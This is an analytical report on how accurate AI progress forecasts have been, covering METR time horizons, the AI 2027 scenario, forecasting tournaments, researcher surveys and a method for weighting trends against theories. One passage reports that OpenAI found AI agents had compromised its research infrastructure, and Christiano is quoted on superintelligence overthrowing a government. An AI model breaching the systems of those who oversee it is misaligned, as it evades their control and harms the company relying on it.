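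METR has since tried to measure the speed-up from AI more directly, in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, but a series of such trials would be a much better basis for the extrapolation than surveys.

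The project's third method extends the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecaster has to guess how much a company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, the coding speed-up and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he had chosen the thresholds and growth rates for all three, and the project's members admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

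### How "AI 2027" has done

The project has also graded its scenario against events. For each measure it asks how fast reality has moved compared with the story, so a pace of 0.5 means half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) arrives at about 65% overall. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
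| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench scores rose by 2.5 points, far less than the 13 the scenario predicted. AI research also sped up less than predicted, mainly because the project had overestimated how much AI was already helping when it wrote the scenario. The scenario described AI agents in 2025 fairly well, predicting that they would transform programming but remain unreliable and little used as personal assistants.

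The scenario's writers did this grading themselves, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but they did not choose the most flattering method. Taking the individual predictions together would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They averaged across categories instead because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Part of that rise may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the SWE-bench miss. There were also new misses. The scenario has China's government merging its AI projects in mid-2026 and giving them priority for computing power, but there was little sign of either. The leading American companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gives them. The largest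 numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, where the project's chosen survey showed no increase. The scenario did better on the gap between the countries. It put Chinese models about six months behind, and they were about four months behind on the Epoch index.

Within three months, METR's findings about Anthropic led the project to move its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the project's August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, a surprise of more than 4.6 bits. The estimate may be too high, since METR's range for the total acceleration from all causes starts at 1.3. If it is right, the project's trend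 model erred in the same direction as METR's seven-month line and Cotra's guess of 24 hours.

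## Direct comparisons of theory-based forecasts and trend extrapolation

AI progress was faster than METR's seven-month doubling trend predicted, but that counts against trend extrapolation only if a theory would have been more accurate. Testing this requires applying both methods to the same questions on the same date, which researchers have almost never done. Most studies of AI forecasts compare groups of people, such as experts and amateurs, without separating those who reasoned from a theory from those who extended a trend. The closest thing to a direct test is a 2022 tournament whose organisers compared the accuracy of participants' forecasts with that of a rule that only extended trends.

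### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts.

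The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions did the same, and the 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar pattern, so expertise seemed to add nothing. Research on expert judgement gives a reason to expect this, because experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their lives.

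These findings describe how the forecasts were spread, not how accurate they were. Human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody could tell which of the dates still in the future was right. If people keep predicting it "in about twenty years", they will be wrong for decades and then right. Someone who made that prediction in 2010 will be right if human-level AI arrives around 2030. Armstrong and Sotala also listed six ways of making a forecast, including causal models and trends, but did not report how well each had done.

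In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues argued that explicit models are more reliable than expert judgement. Part of their evidence came from other fields, where a simple formula designed by an expert often predicts better than the expert does. But their models can be causal, like a theory, or non-causal, like Moore's law. Their argument is a good reason to write down one's assumptions, and it doesn't favour theory-based forecasts over trend extrapolation or the reverse.

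One of Armstrong and colleagues' case studies is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers proposed that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were relying on their own record of getting useful results from simple models of complex problems. Dreyfus predicted disappointment because early successes in AI had led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Both forecasts extended a past pattern, but they differed because the organisers and Dreyfus had chosen different patterns.

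### How widespread the hype was

Muehlhauser found less data than one might expect behind the common argument that current forecasts must be too early because AI has always been over-hyped. That argument is itself a small trend extrapolation. On his reading of the histories, optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterward, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, some of which were commercially useful. One of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

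Some of the famous optimists were also less rash than the quotations suggest. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Others, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, were as rash as their reputation. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back sixteen years and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

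Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of one collection of forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups influence each other, so their forecasts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Optimism among one early group is a weak reason to discount forecasts that other people made by other methods fifty years later.

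### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions on all four subjects and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

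The institute compared the participants' forecasts with a forecast of no change and an extrapolation of the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but no such evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

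This is the best evidence for trend extrapolation, but it is only weak evidence about theories of intelligence. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Questions that resolve on a regularly published number also suit a trend rule, because they usually have past data to extrapolate. The participants were free to extrapolate trends themselves, so the comparison tested their judgement against a formula rather than theory against trend extrapolation. Most of the questions were unrelated to AI, and the institute's summary combines all subjects when it compares participants with the two rules, so it doesn't show whether the trend rule also did better on AI.

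The summary does give the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
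| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters especially. Each of the four outcomes favours the experts over the superforecasters by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to one. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they should count as little more than one or two separate results.

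Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. Neither group was generally sceptical about technology, as both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

There is some evidence that XPT participants would have forecast AI progress more accurately by trusting trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with ranges Epoch AI had estimated, largely from past trends. The experts among the participants included specialists in subjects other than AI.

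| Quantity | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.2–1.6 times |

Over eight years, spending multiplies by 2.3 if it grows 11% a year, by 10 at 34%, and by 180 at 91%. Some teams argued that the recent increases could not continue for many more years. This was a small, reasonable theory about budgets, but companies kept increasing their spending. Computation in the largest training runs grew far faster than falling prices alone would have allowed, and algorithms also improved much faster than either group expected.

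Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the tournament gives little help in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

### Surveys and contests about AI

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked their answers about seven years later and found them remarkably good. Six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had been badly wrong only about the video game *Angry Birds*. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at it by then.

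Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were far less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had come sooner than forecast and none later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached, such as winning at poker.

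Alexander suspects that people answer such questions according to how hard a task sounds. In both years, researchers said that moderately hard tasks were roughly five to ten years away, which happened to be about right in 2016 but was much too long in 2022. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. The 2016 group gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for the full automation of every occupation. Forecasts based on a theory or a trend would not differ by 77 years on nearly the same question.

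The 2016 forecasts also look less accurate now than when Alexander praised them, because he could score only the milestones that were due early. The researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026, forty years earlier. The 2022 group had moved the date to 2037, still eleven years too late.

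People on forecasting sites tend to have more practice, but they have also found AI difficult to forecast. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions with deadlines from six months to several years away. The Metaculus crowd averaged a log score of 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. A forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors cancelled out in the overall average. The benchmark results are the most relevant, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of papers in a given six months may depend on conference dates.

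Metaculus forecasts have at least beaten Laplace's rule of succession, a very simple rule that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. In a comparison by Vasco Grilo, which Alexander cites, the forecasts scored better by 0.88 points on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. The rule is a weaker benchmark than a trend line because it ignores whether the events are becoming more frequent.

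Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores were in the far upper tail of what forecasters had considered possible. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters did not. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, so it is clearer that the groups underestimated progress than which group did so most.

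### The 2025 survey by AI Digest

The pattern changed in a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes the survey. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows some of the final results, which Epoch AI published.

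| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
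| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except for a large miss on Cybench, where some respondents had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores. The FrontierMath forecast deserves less credit, because it would have been far too low without the respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3, partway through the survey. o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast of everyone who had answered before the announcement.

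Extending the trend underestimated revenue growth. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have reached only $19.2 billion.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a year or so did not show whose long-range view was better. Forecasters also do not always underestimate AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* collects published predictions about that year and finds that most overestimated AI, although people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish a prediction.

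Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, used both trends and judgement for her 2026 forecasts. She extended the recent trend to forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169, but it had reached 174 by November. Using judgement, she was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That now looks wrong, unless "from scratch" includes choosing the problem. The trend forecast also underestimated progress, but by much less.

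### Early results from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, partly to track whose predictions prove accurate. The panel began in the summer of 2025, so there has been little time to score it, but one question has already resolved. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Aigazine reports that the experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

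The panel answered in August and September 2025. Two problems on the list have since been solved: Navier–Stokes a year later, and the Riemann hypothesis two months after that. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over five years, they would have given about 4% to the first year, which corresponds to 4.6 bits of surprise. Trend extrapolation would have done no better, because AI had never solved one of these problems and so there was no trend to extend.

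The Forecasting Research Institute had more success extrapolating a trend from its own benchmark, ForecastBench, on which AI models and people give probabilities for future events. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported average scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the 0.020 gap in about 15 months. The projected date for matching superforecasters was late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

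That forecast appears to have come true, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This is uncertain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The forecast also had an unusual advantage. Its threshold was a measured score on the same scale as the trend, so nobody needed a theory to determine what score the trend had to reach.

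### Matching theories with the trends of their day

The historical cases allow a rougher comparison. For each theory-based forecast, the table gives the simplest extrapolation of measurements that existed on the date shown. "None" means there was no usable series. The "AI 2027" row applies that model's doubling times to METR's 50% horizon, starting from one hour in February 2025.

| Case | Theory's forecast | Series at the time | Simple extension | Outcome |
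|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machines do well at the imitation game by about 2000 | None | – | About 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is chess champion by 1967 | None | – | 1997 |
| Lenat, 1989 | 50 million Cyc entries by the end of 1994 | Half a million entries in five years | About 1 million | About 1 million in 1995 |
| Winograd challenge, 2018 | No high score without common sense | 58% in 2016, 57% in 2018 | Under 60% in 2019 | 90% in November 2019 |
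| Cotra on computation, 2020 | Largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | Doubling every 3.5 months | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cotra on algorithms, 2020 | 3–6 times as efficient by 2025 | Doubling every 16 months | 13 times | About 240 times |
| Olympiad bet, 2022 | 8% (Christiano) or 16% (Yudkowsky) for gold by 2025 | None | – | Gold in 2025 |
| Chollet's ARC-AGI-1, mid-2024 | Deep learning cannot come close | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | About 6% at the end of 2024 | 75.7% in December 2024 |
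| "AI 2027", April 2025 | Horizon of about 7 hours in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours | About 12 hours |

In three of the nine cases, a forecaster would have had no trend to extrapolate. Turing and Simon were writing when there were hardly any programs to measure, and Christiano could find no trend for theorem proving. The same is true of several forecasts outside the table. Bender and Koller had no agreed measure of understanding, and Patel has none for learning on the job. Theory has often been the only basis for a forecast, which is one reason its record contains so many failures.

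Among the other six cases, trend extrapolation was clearly more accurate for Cyc. Lenat's staff had entered about 100,000 items a year, and continuing at that rate gives almost exactly the number they reached, though the match is partly luck because they changed how they counted. Extrapolation also came closer on algorithms, but its forecast was still 18 times too low. The theory-based forecasts were better on computation and on the time horizon. However, Cotra's estimate of the largest training run did not depend on her theory about brains. She had considered how much companies would be willing to spend, which the extrapolation left out.

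Both theory-based forecasts and trend extrapolation failed to predict progress on ARC and the Winograd challenge. At the earlier ARC trend of 1.25 points a year, models would have taken until about 2080 to reach the score that o3 achieved within months. Scores that stay near the bottom of a test are weak evidence that progress is slow, as the sudden jumps in language models' arithmetic show. The low scores also seemed to confirm the theories, since both Chollet and the creators of the Winograd challenge had reasons to expect them.

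Each method did better in two comparisons and both failed in two others, which is weak evidence for either. Lenat and Cotra published their numbers, but nobody made most of the trend forecasts in the table at the time, so someone has to choose the series, the starting year and the shape of the curve in hindsight. The choice of series could easily change the result. For example, the trend forecast does worse than "AI 2027" with METR's seven-month doubling time but better with its 3.5-month one.

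Hindsight usually makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it was. Historians tend to remember Moore's law, which continued for decades, and forget trends that didn't last, such as the doubling of training computation every three and a half months. Some of the trends that look best now had not been plotted when they would have been useful for forecasting. METR's graph goes back to 2019, but METR first drew it in 2025, and the line through the mathematics tests appeared only after the gold medal.

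This objection applies less to the 2022 tournament, because its trend rule covered many questions instead of a few favourable cases. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

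## What the record implies for current forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI would be able to do expert work ranged from 2027 to about 2050. Most of the forecasters had seen the same benchmark results. They disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI could do much of the research that improves AI.

### The main forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 it was mainly forecasting the Automated Coder, AI that could replace a company's programmers. In November Lifland and colleagues concentrated on two later milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their theory is that each generation of AI will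 speed up research on the next. Their forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 implies an Automated Coder by then too, since an AI that could replace every researcher could presumably also replace the programmers.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this theory with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which a company's AI finds better algorithms, which make it better at finding more of them, while the company's computing power stays fixed and its data roughly fixed. Suppose doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the research the AI can do. The loop then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Kokotajlo thinks a long acceleration is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too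 weak to be confident of one.

Two other forecasts from that November are also early. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel revised his forecast to say that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest. Paul Christiano, who had once put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad at 8%, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government within a year.

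In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates, around 2050, for when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are medians of many people's answers, so they don't reflect a single theory. But they imply either that progress will slow greatly or that AI will take decades to surpass such professionals in at least one occupation.

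Other researchers think language models will not produce AGI however large they get. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Chollet argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Marcus gave the clearest date when he offered to bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

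| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
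| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
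| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Marcus, 2022 | AGI | Not by 2029 |

### Different milestones and conditions

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI research is one occupation, and many of its results are easy to measure. The panel's question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one in which AI beats professionals. If AI did so in 95% of those occupations by 2032 and in the last one in 2050, a forecast of 2050 would be right, even though AI would have transformed office work long before.

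Different milestones don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Beating the top experts at virtually all tasks should be at least as hard as beating good professionals in every office job. Yet Lifland and his colleagues give the first at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the median panellist expects the second about twenty years after that. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some members may now expect earlier dates.

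The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The panel's medians leave out the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone this century, which makes them earlier. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies will develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

OpenAI has already slowed its AI development at least once. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A partial restriction may cause less delay. When OpenAI tightened security on its Astra models in August, researchers made up for about 85% of the resulting drop by moving computing power to other models.

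Lifland and his colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a much longer pause. If companies or governments agree to one, nobody will be able to tell whether their 2027 forecast was right.

### Which step is most likely to fail

The forecasters in this history most often went wrong by claiming that AI lacked an essential ingredient, guessing a threshold, or relying on a single growth rate. Claims about a missing ingredient have the worst record. Bender and Koller, LeCun, and Chollet each named something that a kind of AI system could not do, and systems of that kind did it within months or years. But Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules, and Brooks has so far been right about robot hands.

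The 2025 survey is hard to score because "current approaches" is vague. If a language model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning became AGI, some respondents could say that this was no longer mere scaling. Patel's current position is more precise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he no longer thinks this will delay the automation of AI research by much. Kokotajlo goes further and expects automated research to remove such weaknesses within a few years.

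The AI Futures Project's forecast depends most on a growth rate, the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and his colleagues use.

That figure is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be from 1.1 to 2.3, or 1.3 with the other companies' models. A factor of 1.3 would be a much weaker reason to move a forecast forward by more than a year.

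Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
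| Keep the runs of the August model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they count for less than five separate pieces of evidence because the methods rely heavily on figures from one company. The February date has the further problem that its method keeps only unusual runs, since the August model had treated a speed-up that large as very unlikely. Either the model or the measurement could be wrong.

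In a typical surviving run, AI had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. Outsiders can partly check this, and the evidence is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, though only on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

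The project's members know that their models can be wrong, but they have not known which way to adjust. The model behind "AI 2027" gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland distrusted it and chose 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked better. Three months later he expected AI to replace even the researchers in 2027. Halstead similarly lowered his model's probabilities for the Automated Coder from 70% and nearly 90% to the 60% and 80% in the first table.

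Erdil's forecast depends on the same feedback loop, but he hedges. Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil gives it about 20%. If one happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one, and if none does, it will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to one. Neither result would be strong evidence by itself, and both men agree that their probabilities are not hugely different.

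The panel's medians don't come with a threshold or growth rate that anyone can check, so the best guide to their accuracy is the record of similar groups. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. That is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late, but it doesn't help much in estimating by how many years.

### OpenAI's research agents

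If AI speeds up AI research, it will break existing trends, because people did almost all of the research in the years those trends cover. OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the following estimates of how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
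|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled in seven months for both lengths of task. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the rates would have risen without any improvement in the models, but if they had become more ambitious, the rates would understate the improvement. The company's September report says that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which suggests the latter.

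The agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. Between August and mid-October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If agents instantly did those shares of the work for a researcher who splits the week evenly between the two, the rest would take 48% of the original time. Automating all of the monitoring would reduce that only to 37.5%, because most of the remaining work is writing code. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks in this way. As of August, its agents also did very little high-level planning.

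OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though some of the increase may reflect more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

These two answers allow a rough estimate of the overall speed-up. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Research progress also requires computing power for experiments, so it should speed up by less. Suppose progress is proportional to Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where L is labour, C is computing power and a is the importance of labour. Losing 40% of the labour hurts as much as losing 30% of the computing power if:

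0.6ᵃ = 0.7¹⁻ᵃ

This gives a ≈ 0.41. Losing the agents would therefore reduce progress to 0.6^0.41, or 81%, of its current speed, so the agents make progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is a large effect for such a new tool, but well below the 1.7 that Lifland and his colleagues infer for Anthropic. The formula is simple, the survey is hypothetical, and the two companies may really differ.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it gives superintelligence within a year. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it compounds, and a single estimate of today's speed-up can't settle the question. But the evidence makes it risky to extend the trends of 2019 to 2025 unchanged,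 since AI already seems to be doing a useful part of the research.

### Combining a trend with a theory

A forecaster who is unsure whether to trust a trend or a theory can use both. Each gets a weight, which is the probability that it is the right guide, and a probability for the milestone. The combined forecast is the weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

- P is the combined probability of the milestone.
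- w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which add up to 1.
- p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the trend model and the theory give to the milestone.

As an illustration with invented numbers, a trend model that extends recent progress might give an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2030. A rival theory, that AI will get stuck on research whose results nobody can check quickly, might imply a 15% chance. A forecaster who trusts the trend model somewhat more might weight the two at 60% and 40%. The combined probability is then 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 54%.

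Suppose that OpenAI repeats its measurements at the end of 2027. The trend model implies a 70% chance that its agents will complete at least 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The chance is 35% under the obstacle theory, because many of those tasks have checkable results. If the agents reach that threshold, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability it implied for that result, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The products are 0.42 and 0.14, so the new weights are 75% for the trend model and 25% for the obstacle theory.

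| | Weight on trend model | Weight on obstacle theory | Chance of milestone by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Agents reach 70% | 75% | 25% | 64% |
| Agents do not reach 70% | 41% | 59% | 42% |

The result moves the forecast by only 10 or 12 points because the trend model and the obstacle theory gave it fairly close probabilities. A better test would be whether METR's staff find AI-designed tests useful by the same date, since nobody can check that kind of work automatically. If the trend model gave this a 60% chance and the obstacle theory 10%, a success would raise the weight on the trend model to 90% and the combined probability to about 74%.

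This calculation keeps the 80% and the 15% fixed. In practice, a good result should also make each model's forecast a little more optimistic, so the full change would be somewhat larger.

Giving weight to several theories would have helped in several of the historical cases. In 2018, the low scores on the Winograd challenge seemed to support both a flat trend and the theory that a high score required common sense. Even a 10% weight on the scaling-centric view would have made the jump to 90% in 2019 much less surprising, and the jump would then have increased that weight. Cotra did something similar when she weighted her six anchors, but all six shared her assumptions about growth, so averaging them could not correct the largest error.

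### Objections to combining forecasts

One objection is that there are too few theories to choose from. A mixture of two models gives no probability to anything that neither of them describes, and AI has often advanced in ways that few people had described beforehand. The forecaster can reserve some weight for "neither", as Cotra did with 10%, but then has to guess how likely the milestone is if neither model is right. With 20% on "neither" and the rest split as before, the combined probability in the example could be from 43% to 63%, depending on that guess.

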